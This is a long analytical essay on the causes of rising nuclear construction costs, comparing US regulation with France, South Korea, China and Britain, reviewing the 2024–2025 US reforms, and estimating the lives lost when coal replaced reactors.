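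Regulation also affected these projects. In 2009 the NRC required new designs to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, and Westinghouse had to rework the building around the reactor. The one-step licence, which was meant to provide certainty, also makes a builder follow the approved design closely. In 2012 inspectors found that some steel reinforcement for Vogtle's foundation did not match the approved design. The owners had to change the steel or get permission to keep it, which delayed the concrete by months. A company building its first AP1000 was bound to discover that some details needed changing, and the licence slowed that learning.

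Steel accounts for only months of the seven-year delay, however, and most of the documented failures would have been expensive under any regulator. The better argument for blaming regulation is indirect. Hardly anyone in the United States had started building a reactor since the 1970s, so the experienced welders, suppliers and managers had retired or moved to other work. If regulators caused that gap, they are partly responsible for its effects on Vogtle and Summer, but so are the oil embargo and cheap gas, which also contributed to it.

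### Which causes were independent of regulation?

Utilities had ordered reactors to meet growth in electricity demand that didn't happen. The slowdown in demand had almost nothing to do with safety regulation, and neither did the inflation of the 1970s, the fall in gas prices after 2008 or the spread of competitive markets. Together, these four changes would probably have ended the boom of the early 1970s, and made a second one difficult, even if the AEC had frozen its rules in 1973.

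The other causes interacted with regulation. New rules hurt builders most when they had started with unfinished designs, and long delays hurt utilities most when they were short of cash. The AEC's secrecy led the public to demand stricter rules, and the accident at Three Mile Island, caused by poor training and faulty equipment, gave the NRC reason to write them. Without the added regulation, many projects would have cost less and a few would have avoided cancellation. Better management or a more honest AEC might have helped as much.

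The causal claim therefore does not explain well why orders collapsed in 1974 and 1975. It better explains the following decade, when utilities that had ordered too many plants kept more of their coal plants than of their reactors. If reactor costs had risen no faster than those of coal plants, dozens of the 124 cancelled reactors might have opened, far fewer than the 1,000 that Andreessen imagines.

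## What do other countries and the recent American reforms show?

American reactor builders faced strict rules, rules that changed during construction, and an industry split among many inexperienced buyers. Because these problems occurred at the same time, American evidence alone can't show which did the most damage. France, South Korea and China also required safe reactors, but their rules were more stable and far fewer companies did the building.

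### France: stable rules, rising costs

France built 58 reactors between the early 1970s and about 2000, which came to supply nearly 80 percent of its electricity. A single state-owned utility, EDF, ordered them in series, starting from a Westinghouse design, and managed construction with its own engineers. Grubler (2010), in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, attributes the programme's success to centralised decisions, standard designs and stable regulation. The average French reactor took 76 months to build, compared with 108 months in a large American sample.

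French costs rose, when they should have held steady or fallen if changing rules and a fragmented industry had been the only problems in the United States. Grubler had no cost figures for individual reactors, so he estimated them from EDF's total annual spending and construction dates. A later summary, *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program* (Grubler, 2012), says costs rose by a factor of 2.5 after inflation, or nearly three if the last reactors are included.

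In 2012 France's national audit office published the actual costs for each pair of reactors. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) used them to show that costs had risen by a factor of only about 1.5 from the first pair to the last. The table compares Grubler's estimates with averages calculated from the audited costs.

| Series, in order | Reactors | Average months to build | Grubler's estimate (1998 francs per kW) | Audited cost (2010 euros per kW) |
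|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP0 | 6 | 63 | 4,900 | 870 |
| CP1 | 18 | 65 | 5,500 | 1,070 |
| CP2 | 10 | 67 | 6,500 | 1,120 |
| P4 | 8 | 78 | 6,900 | 1,280 |
| P'4 | 12 | 90 | 8,400 | 1,220 |
| N4 | 4 | 126 | 11,000–13,300 | 1,440 |

The factor of 1.5 compares Fessenheim, the first pair of reactors, with Civaux, the last, and the choice of reactors affects the result. Chooz, the other N4 pair, cost nearly twice as much per kilowatt as Fessenheim, and the average for the N4 series is about 65 percent above the average for the first series. Grubler's estimates also appear to include interest during construction, which the audited costs leave out. Since the N4 reactors took twice as long to build as the first series, interest could explain part of the disagreement. On any of these figures, French costs rose much less than American ones. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque put the cost of the last American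 plant at seven times that of the first.

Grubler blames most of the French cost increase on EDF and its partners, who kept changing the design. EDF wanted larger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French equipment in them, and the state's nuclear research agency wanted a wholly French design, which became the N4. The changes improved some safety features, but he thinks safety was never the main motive and probably added little to the cost. EDF had also built more capacity than it needed, so after 1981 it stretched out construction to keep its workforce together.

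Escobar Rangel and Lévêque agree about the design changes. In their model, each additional reactor of the same type lowered the cost of the next by about 0.6 percent, while each additional reactor of any type was associated with a cost increase of about 1.2 percent, because EDF moved on to bigger and more complicated plants as it gained experience. These estimates are rough because size, experience and construction time rose together so closely that an ordinary regression could not separate their effects, and they had to use a method that combines related variables.

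They give safety a larger role in construction costs than Grubler does, because reactors with fewer emergency shutdowns had cost more to build. But a plant's later shutdown record doesn't measure how strict the rules were when it was built, and they admit that they could not measure regulatory activity directly. France had no fully independent nuclear regulator until 2006, after the last of these reactors was finished.

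French costs show that a builder can lose the benefits of repetition even when regulation isn't the cause. Still, costs rose less in France than in the United States, which is good evidence that the American increase was avoidable. France had stable rules, a single capable builder and a public with little power to delay construction, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rules or the builder did more to limit the increase.

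France later lost much of this advantage. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) reports that EDF expected its next reactor, Flamanville 3, to cost €3.2 billion and take 54 months. It took 17 years and cost more than €23 billion. ITIF says one lesson the French drew was to design for ease of construction rather than for innovation and "unnecessary safety features". Flamanville 3's design, the EPR, does have expensive protections, including a double containment wall and a structure to catch a molten core. But EDF also spent years repairing faulty welds, a problem unrelated to excessive caution.

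### South Korea: repetition and forged certificates

South Korea is the usual example of a country where reactors became cheaper. It bought its first reactors from foreign companies in the 1970s, then developed its own model from an American design. One state-owned company, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power (KHNP), owns and operates all the country's reactors. In 2009 a Korean consortium won a contract to build four reactors in the United Arab Emirates for $18.6 billion, reportedly about half of what the French company Areva had bid. In MIT Technology Review's *How greed and corruption blew up South Korea's nuclear industry*, Lee Hee-yong, who led the Korean bid, credited decades of building to the same template with the same suppliers.

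Park Jong-woon, a former manager at the company, gave a less flattering explanation. He said that KHNP added many safety features to its next design after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, then removed 80 to 90 percent of them because they would make the reactor too expensive to export. He said it also dropped a planned second containment wall. If he is right, the Korean reactor was cheaper than the French one partly because it had less protection. His account explains the difference between the two bids better than it explains decades of falling Korean costs, since leaving out new features doesn't make a reactor cheaper than the one before it.

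In November 2012 the government disclosed that suppliers had forged about 60 quality certificates covering 7,682 components, delivered over ten years. World Nuclear News' *Korea probes forged quality certificates* describes these parts as not critical to safety. In May 2013, however, the regulator found forged test documents for safety-related control cables at four reactors, and ordered KHNP to stop the reactors and replace the cables. The country struggled to meet electricity demand that summer. Investigators found that about 1 percent of documents were forged (277 of 22,000 at 20 reactors and 2,010 of 218,000 at eight others), according to World Nuclear News' *Indictments for South Korea forgery scandal*. The courts eventually sentenced 68 people, including KHNP's former president.

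The forgeries weaken Korea's value as a model, although they can't explain why its reactors were cheap, because costs had begun to fall long before the earliest certificates in the case. The regulator required the tests, but for years neither it nor KHNP noticed that some had never taken place. A country can therefore have strict rules that its builders don't follow, which a comparison of written rules would miss.

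More recently, South Korea has also had trouble with changes during construction. POWER's *Saeul 3's Nine-Year Nuclear Odyssey to Operation* attributes the Saeul 3 reactor's long construction to a reversal in national nuclear policy and to newer safety requirements that builders had to meet partway through.

### The dispute over seven countries

*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) provides the broadest comparison, with overnight costs for 349 reactors in the United States, France, Canada, West Germany, Japan, India and South Korea. Costs rose much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and South Korea's fell by half between its first reactor and its most recent ones. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus conclude that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

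Two groups of critics objected. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) argue that costs rose from the 1970s onwards in almost every country in the study. The exception is South Korea, whose figures came from its own nuclear utility and were not independently audited. Costs also fell among the small American demonstration plants of the 1950s and early 1960s, but the critics think these plants are a poor guide to the large reactors that came later. They add that the French audit left out €10 billion of engineering and start-up costs. Including these costs would raise the French total by about 14 percent, but would change the trend only if the later reactors accounted for a disproportionate share of them.

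In *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues found that the study they examined gives the number of South Korean reactors as 24, 25, 26 and 28 in different places. They suspect that the utility supplied estimates for some unfinished plants. In their sample of 180 reactors in seven countries, more than 97 percent went over budget. The average overrun was 117 percent, compared with 13 percent for coal, gas and similar plants and 1 percent for solar farms.

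Both groups object most strongly that overnight costs leave out interest, which averaged 46 percent of an American reactor's upfront cost. *Apples and oranges* (Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip, 2017), the original authors' reply, argues that including interest would mix the cost of building a reactor with each country's financial conditions, which vary enough to hide any trend in that cost. It also says the critics confuse whether reactors cost more than planned with whether each reactor costs more than the last.

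Each side is right about a different question. An investor needs to know the full price, including interest and the chance of an overrun. Overnight costs are better for judging whether builders learned from experience, because interest rates can rise without builders getting worse at their work. Neither measure is ideal for judging regulators, since overnight costs leave out the interest added by delays and full costs also reflect changes in interest rates.

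The critics don't dispute that the American increase was exceptionally large, and the original researchers don't think regulation alone explains it. The Breakthrough Institute's summary of the study, which now offers the cost data for download, lists standard designs, several reactors at one site, a single developer and stable regulation as likely ways to keep costs down. It adds that demand and industry structure may matter just as much.

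### China: tighter safety at stable cost

China had 58 operating reactors in 2024 and more than 30 under construction in 2025. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), a comment in Nature, collected public figures on the cost of Chinese plants. Overnight costs halved by the early 2000s and have changed little since. Chinese builders typically finish a reactor in five to six years.

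The researchers attribute most of the saving to replacing imported parts with Chinese ones. Some components, such as tubes and charging pumps, cost half as much when Chinese factories made them. The state also lent money at low interest rates to the companies that own the plants and guaranteed stable prices for their electricity, and a growing market gave suppliers confidence that more orders would follow. The researchers also credit stable regulation, but the study doesn't show how much it contributed, because China had all these advantages at the same time.

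After the Fukushima accident in 2011, China suspended approvals of new reactors for about a year and a half, then required more advanced safety features. Construction costs nonetheless stayed roughly stable. Stricter requirements therefore need not make reactors much more expensive if a country has experienced suppliers and applies the changes in an orderly way.

China also had trouble with unfamiliar designs. Its first AP1000 took a little over nine years to build, and the same model took about ten at Vogtle. Its first EPR, the model used at Flamanville, took about nine. Chinese builders had experience by then and faced no American lawsuits, so much of the delay must have come from the difficulty of building a complicated design for the first time.

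These results are a limited guide for other countries. No independent auditor has checked the Chinese figures, and the researchers advise caution in comparing costs between countries because exchange rates and inflation differ. A country that already makes its own pumps can't save money by replacing imports. China's government also owns the builders, lends them money and controls the courts, so it can offer a stability that the United States could not copy without changing much more than its nuclear rules.

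### The cheap builders used LNT and ALARA too

France, South Korea and China also use the two principles that some critics of American regulation blame, the LNT model of radiation risk and the ALARA rule on doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most governments follow, has long based its system on both. A European directive of 1980 made ALARA binding on France in the middle of its building programme. South Korean law and the basic radiation standard that China adopted in 2002 also require ALARA.

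The dose limits in these countries are often stricter than the American ones. The American limit for nuclear workers is 5 rem in any year, while China's is an average of 2 rem a year over five years and France's is also 2 rem a year. In a 2005 report, the French academies of science and medicine criticised LNT as a guide to the effects of small doses, but the government kept the rule.

LNT and ALARA therefore can't have been enough on their own to make reactors unaffordable. They may still have added to the cost, since ALARA depends on what an official considers reasonable. A French engineer who could agree on a shielding plan with a few familiar regulators may have spent much less than an American one who had to defend every choice at a public hearing. So the way the United States applied ALARA could have been expensive even if the rule itself was not. Testing this would require comparing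 what similar plants in different countries spent on reducing routine doses, which none of these cost studies does.

### Britain's official diagnosis

In November 2025, Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, gave the overregulation view strong official support. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* calls Britain "the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects". World Nuclear News' *Radical reforms needed to UK nuclear regulation, says taskforce* quotes the taskforce as saying that regulation is "central" to the country's decline.

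Hinkley Point C, the nuclear station under construction in Somerset, illustrates the complaint. Its measures to protect fish are expected to cost about £700 million. EDF, which is building it, says that British rules forced it to make 7,000 changes to the EPR reactor design and use 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. EDF has an interest in blaming the rules, however. Reactors of the same design also ran many years late in France and Finland, under different regulators, so British rules can't explain all of Hinkley's problems.

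The taskforce's conclusion deserves weight because its members included nuclear engineers and it consulted both companies and regulators. But the prime minister had asked it to propose radical reforms of regulation, according to Fingleton's covering letter. Its assignment did not include estimating how much of the cost came from regulation and how much from poor management or a lack of repeat orders. The conclusion is therefore better evidence that British regulation wastes money than that regulation is the main cause of British costs.

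The UK government accepted the principle of all 47 recommendations. World Nuclear News' *UK implementing nuclear regulatory review recommendations* reports that the government expects to complete the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament passes the necessary laws in time. The reforms' effect on construction costs will take much longer to appear.

### The American reforms since 2024

In July 2024 President Joe Biden signed the ADVANCE Act, which the Senate had passed 88 to 2. It cut Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) fees for developers of advanced reactors and set deadlines for some reviews. It also required the NRC to add to its mission statement the goal of not unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. That goal is close to Crawford's idea of making reviewers weigh the harm of delay.

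President Donald Trump went much further in May 2025, when he signed four executive orders on nuclear power. They set goals of quadrupling American nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and having ten large reactors under construction by 2030. One order directed the NRC to decide on a new reactor within 18 months of an application and to reconsider both LNT and ALARA. Another created a programme for the Department of Energy to authorise test reactors without going through the NRC, with the goal of having three of them sustain a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. The department selected 11 projects for the programme in August 2025.

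Some of these changes took effect quickly, while others require the NRC to propose a rule, take comments and then issue a final version.

| Change | Date | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| ADVANCE Act | July 2024 | Law |
| New NRC mission statement | January 2025 | Adopted |
| Executive orders | May 2025 | Binding on officials, but most NRC rules change only through rulemaking |
| Energy Department test-reactor programme | 2025 | In operation |
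| Removal of ALARA from the Energy Department's internal directives | January 2026 | Ordered by the energy secretary |
| Removal of ALARA from NRC rules | July 2026 | Proposed, with LNT and the dose limits kept |

The NRC's proposal is more cautious than the executive order, which criticised LNT as well as ALARA. It is also a useful test of critics' claims about the two rules. If ALARA was a major expense, new plants should need noticeably less shielding and filtering without it, but if most of the cost comes from preventing accidents, dropping it will make little difference.

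By the end of 2025 the NRC had issued construction permits for four reactors of new kinds, in three projects. Two of the projects belong to Kairos Power, in Tennessee, and the third to Abilene Christian University, in Texas. All four are small test, demonstration or research reactors. Kairos had begun nuclear construction on one, and none was running. A commercial plant that TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, wants to build in Wyoming was further from completion but more important to the test. The NRC's staff finished its safety review of the plant in December 2025, after about 18 months instead of the planned 27, and found no safety reason to refuse a permit.

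These early permits are weak evidence for the reforms. Kairos received its first permit in December 2023, about two years after the NRC began its review and before the ADVANCE Act became law. So the NRC could approve an unusual design fairly quickly before the reforms, at least when the reactor was small.

Regulatory approval also doesn't guarantee that a plant will be built. NuScale, an Oregon company, says it spent more than $500 million preparing to seek the NRC's approval for its small reactor. It got that approval, but in November 2023 it and a group of Utah utilities cancelled their first project before construction began. The expected price of the electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour, mainly because of higher interest rates and more expensive steel and other materials, and too few utilities had agreed to buy it. Cheaper licensing would have helped NuScale but would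 not have prevented most of that increase.

### Is AI an excuse for weaker nuclear safety?

Companies that build AI are among the main customers for new reactors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are investing in nuclear power for their data centres. One of the 2025 executive orders treats certain AI data centres as defence facilities that advanced reactors should supply.

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who have worked on the safety of nuclear and other critical systems, object to this in *Fission for Algorithms*, a 2025 report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that governments and companies are using AI's demand for electricity, and the fear of losing an AI race to China, to justify weakening nuclear safety. They oppose fixed deadlines for reviews, weaker radiation standards and ways to bypass the NRC. They also criticise plans to draft licensing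 documents with generative AI. In their view, engineers find a plant's weaknesses by working through the safety analysis, and a fluent document written by a language model could hide that nobody has done this work.

Their concern about deadlines is strongest for new designs. A regulator can review the tenth copy of a reactor quickly because many of its problems showed up in the first nine. The AEC had no such experience when it approved the large reactors of the 1960s. The NRC's independence has also suffered. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a specific reason. If staff members think they could lose their jobs for refusing an application, they may feel bound to approve it by the deadline.

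Reformers answer that the old system was unsafe in a less visible way. The order on the NRC says the agency tried to protect Americans from remote risks without considering the severe harm caused by that caution, an argument close to Andreessen's. Supporters also say that many of the new reactors are small and can cool themselves without pumps or operators, so rules written for large plants make little sense for them. The charge that AI is only a pretext is weak in the case of the ADVANCE Act, because members of both parties in Congress worked on it for years and did much of that work before the AI boom.

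The urgency of the AI race is a weaker argument for the reforms. A large reactor permitted in 2026 would probably not produce electricity until the early 2030s, even if it were built as quickly as reactors in China. A company that needs power for a data centre next year will have to get it elsewhere, so shortening a safety review by six months would do little to help it. The reformers' better argument is that the country would benefit from cheap, reliable nuclear power whether or not AI companies buy it.

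### What would settle it?

The overregulation view would gain strong support if companies built several copies of the same reactor under the new rules, each at a much lower real cost than Vogtle and with fewer hours of redesign and inspection. An even better comparison would be between two nearly identical reactors, one authorised by the Energy Department and the other licensed by the NRC. If the reactor authorised by the Energy Department cost 40 percent less and ran equally well, it would be hard to deny that the NRC's process was expensive.

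The opposite view would gain support if the NRC approved reactors within 18 months and companies still ran far over budget because of late parts, unfinished drawings or inexperienced crews. It would also gain support if companies held permits but chose not to build, as happened with ten of the 14 earlier combined licences. The failure of the first plant alone would be weak evidence, because first plants have been slow almost everywhere.

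Lower costs could have other causes. Technology companies may pay more for electricity than ordinary utilities, the government may provide cheap loans, and some of the new designs are much smaller than any American power reactor now running. Researchers will have to compare the labor hours and materials used to build each plant, because a lower price alone could reflect a subsidy. They will also need data from at least the second and third plants built to a design, which are unlikely to be finished before the mid-2030s.

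Safety will take even longer to judge. Suppose the chance of a serious accident was one in 10,000 per reactor per year under the old rules and is one in 1,000 under the new ones. If 20 reactors ran for ten years under the new rules, there would still be about an 82 percent chance of no serious accident. A decade without one would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the reforms had made reactors ten times more dangerous. Unplanned shutdowns, failed safety equipment and inspection findings would give an earlier warning if the NRC and the Energy Department keep collecting this data and publish it.

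## What did the missing reactors cost in lives and emissions?

When a country builds fewer reactors, it usually burns more coal or gas, and coal smoke kills people. Whether building fewer reactors did more harm than the regulation prevented depends on how deadly the other fuels are, which of them the missing reactors would have replaced, and how many accidents the regulation prevented.

### Deaths per unit of electricity

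Researchers compare the safety of energy sources by deaths per terawatt-hour (TWh). A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, or about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. The death rate includes deaths from air pollution and accidents, starting at the mine or gas well. Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* puts the rate at 24.6 for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.03 for nuclear power.

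A one-gigawatt reactor that runs about 90 percent of the time produces about 8 TWh a year, so each year it prevents:

8 × (death rate of the fuel it replaces − 0.03)

The reactor would prevent about 197 deaths a year if it replaced coal, and about 22 if it replaced gas. The estimate varies even more with the type of coal plant.

| What the reactor replaces | Deaths per TWh | Deaths prevented per year |
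|---|---|---|
| Coal, world average on newer research | 93–224 | 740–1,790 |
| Coal, European plants | 24.6 | 197 |
| Gas, European plants | 2.8 | 22 |
| Coal, American plants in 2020 | about 2 | about 16 |

The European rates for coal and gas come from a 2007 article in The Lancet, and Our World in Data's *Death rates from energy production per TWh* (2026) still uses them. They are probably too low for the world as a whole, because many countries' plants are dirtier than Europe's and closer to large cities. Applying these rates to the world's fossil-fuel electricity in 2021 gives 280,000 deaths a year, while newer research on air pollution implies 1.1 to 2.55 million.

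These figures are too high for a modern coal plant with good pollution controls. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (Science, 2023) estimated that soot from American coal plants killed about 43,000 people over 65 each year between 1999 and 2007, or roughly 22 deaths per TWh. By 2020 the toll had fallen to about 1,600 a year, or two per TWh, because utilities had closed many plants and fitted others with scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke. Their method differs from the Lancet article's, so the table doesn't prove that clean coal is safer than gas. But a reactor that opened in 1985 would have saved far more lives each year in its first decades than it would now.

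Scrubbers do little to cut a coal plant's carbon dioxide emissions, so a reactor that replaces coal avoids nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year whether or not the plant has them. A reactor that replaces gas avoids a little over 4 million tonnes.

Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, applied this method to every reactor in the world. They estimated that nuclear power prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, along with 64 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, which is more than two years of the world's fossil-fuel emissions. The death rates they used could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. They assumed that without nuclear power, coal would have supplied about 95 percent of that electricity. If gas had supplied all of it instead, nuclear power would have prevented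 about a tenth as many deaths.

Coal is the better guess for most of that period. Utilities built most of their reactors before 1990, when efficient gas plants were not yet available and wind and solar power barely existed. Benjamin Sovacool and colleagues criticized the estimate in a published comment, and Kharecha and Hansen replied in *Response to comment on "Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions"* (2013) that they had never presumed nuclear power to be the only major alternative to fossil fuels. However, their estimate covers reactors that exist, so it shows that nuclear electricity was worth having but doesn't measure how many more reactors anyone would have built.

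### How many people did the accidents kill?

Our World in Data calculates its nuclear death rate by dividing 2,747 deaths (433 from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima) by the 96,876 TWh that the world's reactors produced between 1965 and 2021. If the Chernobyl figure is far too low, the death rate is far too low as well.

Estimates of Chernobyl's death toll run from a few dozen to nearly a million. The United Nations' committee on radiation conclusively attributes 43 deaths to the accident, according to Kharecha and Hansen: 28 plant staff and emergency workers, and 15 people with thyroid cancer. In 2005 a group of UN agencies predicted up to 4,000 deaths among the roughly 600,000 people who received the highest doses. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) predicted 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. *The Other Report on Chernobyl*, which a Green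 member of the European Parliament commissioned in the same year, estimated 30,000 to 60,000 deaths worldwide. Alexey Yablokov and two co-authors claimed 985,000 deaths by 2004.

Most of the disagreement is about tiny doses to enormous numbers of people. Suppose 600 million Europeans each received an extra 0.05 rem, less than three months' worth of natural radiation. Under the LNT model, with one cancer death for every 2,000 rem, that would kill 15,000 people. About 120 million of them will die of cancer anyway, so nobody could detect the extra 15,000 in death counts. A researcher who rejects LNT at low doses, or who counts only confirmed deaths, gets a number close to the UN committee's. Yablokov's figure comes instead from blaming radiation for the higher death rates in contaminated regions, at a time when death rates were soaring across the former Soviet Union for reasons such as alcohol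 and economic collapse.

| Deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per TWh |
|---|---|
| 43 | 0.02 |
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 60,000 | 0.64 |
| 985,000 | 10.2 |

Even if Chernobyl killed 60,000 people, nuclear power would be more than four times safer than gas and nearly 40 times safer than European coal. Chernobyl would have to have killed about 270,000 people for nuclear power to be as deadly as gas. Only Yablokov's estimate is that high, and even by that estimate, nuclear power's death rate is less than half that of European coal.

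At Fukushima, radiation has killed few people, if any, and one projection puts the eventual number of radiation deaths at 130. The evacuation killed many more. More than 150,000 people left their homes, and many of the dead were old or sick people whom the authorities had rushed out of hospitals and nursing homes. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, by Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, puts the deaths from the evacuation at 1,232, while Our World in Data bases its total on a later, higher government count. These deaths belong in the accident's total because reactor meltdowns lead to evacuations, but a slower and more selective evacuation could have avoided some of them.

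Counting deaths also leaves out most of the financial harm. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and dismantling the Fukushima plant would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion.

### What happened when working reactors closed

When a working reactor closes, researchers can observe which other plants produce more electricity. They still have to estimate what would have happened if the reactor had kept running, but they don't have to imagine decades of alternative history.

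Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011, after Fukushima, and more in the following years. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much each German power plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. The data covered 2010 to 2019, and the model took account of demand, fuel prices, the supply of renewable electricity and limits on transmission (Deschenes, 2022, *Out of phase*). They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the missing electricity. Germany was building wind and solar power quickly, and this new supply would have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open.

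Jarvis and colleagues put the social cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. People often quote a higher figure, about $12 billion a year, from their 2019 working paper. The estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year, reported in the Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*, also comes from the working paper.

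Even the lower range is hard to justify by the risk of an accident. If an accident in Germany cost as much as Fukushima, about €180 billion, closing the reactors would break even only if they would otherwise have had one every 22 to 60 years. Up to 2011, cores had melted in five commercial power reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, over about 14,500 reactor-years of operation worldwide. At that rate, ten reactors would have a meltdown about once in 300 years. Someone who thinks a German accident would have cost ten times as much as Fukushima could still defend the closures, as could someone who cares a great deal about nuclear waste.

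Japan lost all its nuclear electricity within 14 months of the accident, as reactors stopped for inspection and did not restart. Utilities burned imported fuel instead, and by the end of 2014 household electricity prices had risen by 38 percent in the Tokyo region but only about 15 percent in regions that had used little nuclear power. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production*, used these differences to study the effects of higher prices in 21 large cities. They found that a 10 percent rise in price reduced electricity use by about 3 percent, and that cold weather killed more people when electricity was expensive, presumably because people heated their homes less. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in these cities from 2011 to 2014, or over 4,500 nationwide if the rest of the country responded the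 same way. These figures don't include deaths from the additional air pollution.

The researchers compare the 4,500 deaths with those from the accident, but the shutdown should be judged against the risk of another accident, because it could not undo the first. If each of 50 reactors had a one in 1,000 chance of a similar accident each year, about three times the worldwide record, the expected number of accidents over four years would be 0.2. That corresponds to about 460 deaths and costs of 4.3 trillion yen, while the replacement fuel alone cost about 3.1 trillion yen a year. A long shutdown of the whole fleet therefore looks like a mistake even on pessimistic assumptions, though a few months to check the plants' tsunami defences would have been much easier to justify. The calculation assumes that the next accident would be no worse than Fukushima, where the wind carried most of the radioactive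 material out to sea.

The closest American example is in the Tennessee Valley. The NRC inspected plants more strictly after Three Mile Island, and in 1985 TVA, the federal utility there, shut down its Browns Ferry and Sequoyah reactors for years. *Nuclear Shutdown, Coal Power Generation, and Infant Health* (Severnini, working paper 2014, published in Nature Energy in 2017) found that TVA's coal plants replaced the lost electricity one for one. In the counties where pollution rose to the highest levels, babies weighed about 134 grams less at birth. According to Science News' *When coal replaces a cleaner energy source, health is on the line*, birth weight did not change near coal plants whose output stayed the same, which supports the view that smoke was the cause.

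But TVA had good reasons to shut the reactors down. Between 1981 and 1984, inspectors had recorded 652 violations at Browns Ferry, the scene of the 1975 cable fire. At Sequoyah, a contractor hired by TVA concluded that operators could not safely shut down the reactors in an accident. Severnini measured the harm the shutdown caused but not the risk it removed. In his model, also limiting pollution from coal plants would avoid the trade-off between radiation and smoke.

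### Reactors that nobody built

The largest estimates are for reactors that were never built. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, worked out two scenarios for what would have happened if the world had kept building reactors as it did in the industry's best years.

| | What happened | Steady growth | Accelerating growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear capacity in 2015 (gigawatts) | 383 | 1,096 | 2,366 |
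| Extra electricity by 2015 (TWh) | – | 69,000 | 186,000 |
| Deaths avoided | – | 4.2 million | 9.5 million |
| Carbon dioxide avoided (billion tonnes) | – | 69 | 174 |

In the first scenario, 30 gigawatts of new reactors open every year from 1985, matching the mid-1980s peak. In the second, construction keeps accelerating as it did from 1960 to 1976. Lang assumes that people would have used the same amount of electricity as they actually did, so every extra terawatt-hour from a reactor replaces one from coal or, once no coal power is left to replace, from gas.

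His death rate for coal, 60 per TWh, comes from a blogger's web page. With the European rate of 24.6, the first scenario would avoid about 1.7 million deaths instead of 4.2 million. Still, 60 is plausible for the world as a whole, and newer research suggests it may be too low.

Lang's construction forecast is much harder to believe. In the notes to the published version, *Nuclear Power Learning and Deployment Rates*, he calls the complete replacement of coal "an unlikely scenario", because cheap electricity would have increased demand. He also projects that costs would have kept falling by 23 percent with each doubling of capacity, as they did for early American reactors. At that rate, an American reactor would have cost $349 per kilowatt in 2015 instead of about $3,900, even with no more construction than actually took place. The $349 figure is less than half of what the cheap reactors of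 the early 1970s cost, adjusted for inflation. Lang replies that no physical law rules this out and that air travel kept getting cheaper and safer over the same period. But many technologies improve quickly at first and then stop, and Koomey and colleagues consider the small plants at the start of his trend a poor guide to later ones. In France, costs rose despite stable rules and strong government support.

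A more modest estimate for the United States starts with the 124 reactors that utilities cancelled. Suppose 50 of them had opened in 1985 as one-gigawatt plants and had replaced coal for 25 years, then gas for 15. They would have prevented about 260,000 deaths and 13 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions. If they had replaced gas for all 40 years, they would have prevented about 44,000 deaths. The figure of 50 reactors is a guess, and the death rates could be wrong by a factor of four, but the loss would still be large.

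This loss was real even though demand for electricity was weak. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so a utility with too many power stations would have kept its reactors running and used its coal plants less. But its customers would have paid for stations they didn't need, and some of that money could have saved lives more cheaply. The United States eventually prevented most of its deaths from coal smoke without building many reactors, partly by making utilities clean up their coal plants. So weak regulation of coal, as well as the shortage of reactors, caused many of the earlier deaths.

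### Did the rules keep accidents rare?

Nuclear power's death rate is low partly because of the rules that its defenders criticise. The containment building at Three Mile Island kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. Chernobyl's reactor had no such building, and its design made it unstable at low power. In 2012 a commission of Japan's parliament called Fukushima a man-made disaster and blamed collusion between the plant's owner and its regulators. Applying today's death rate to reactors built under much lighter rules would assume that the stricter rules prevented no deaths.

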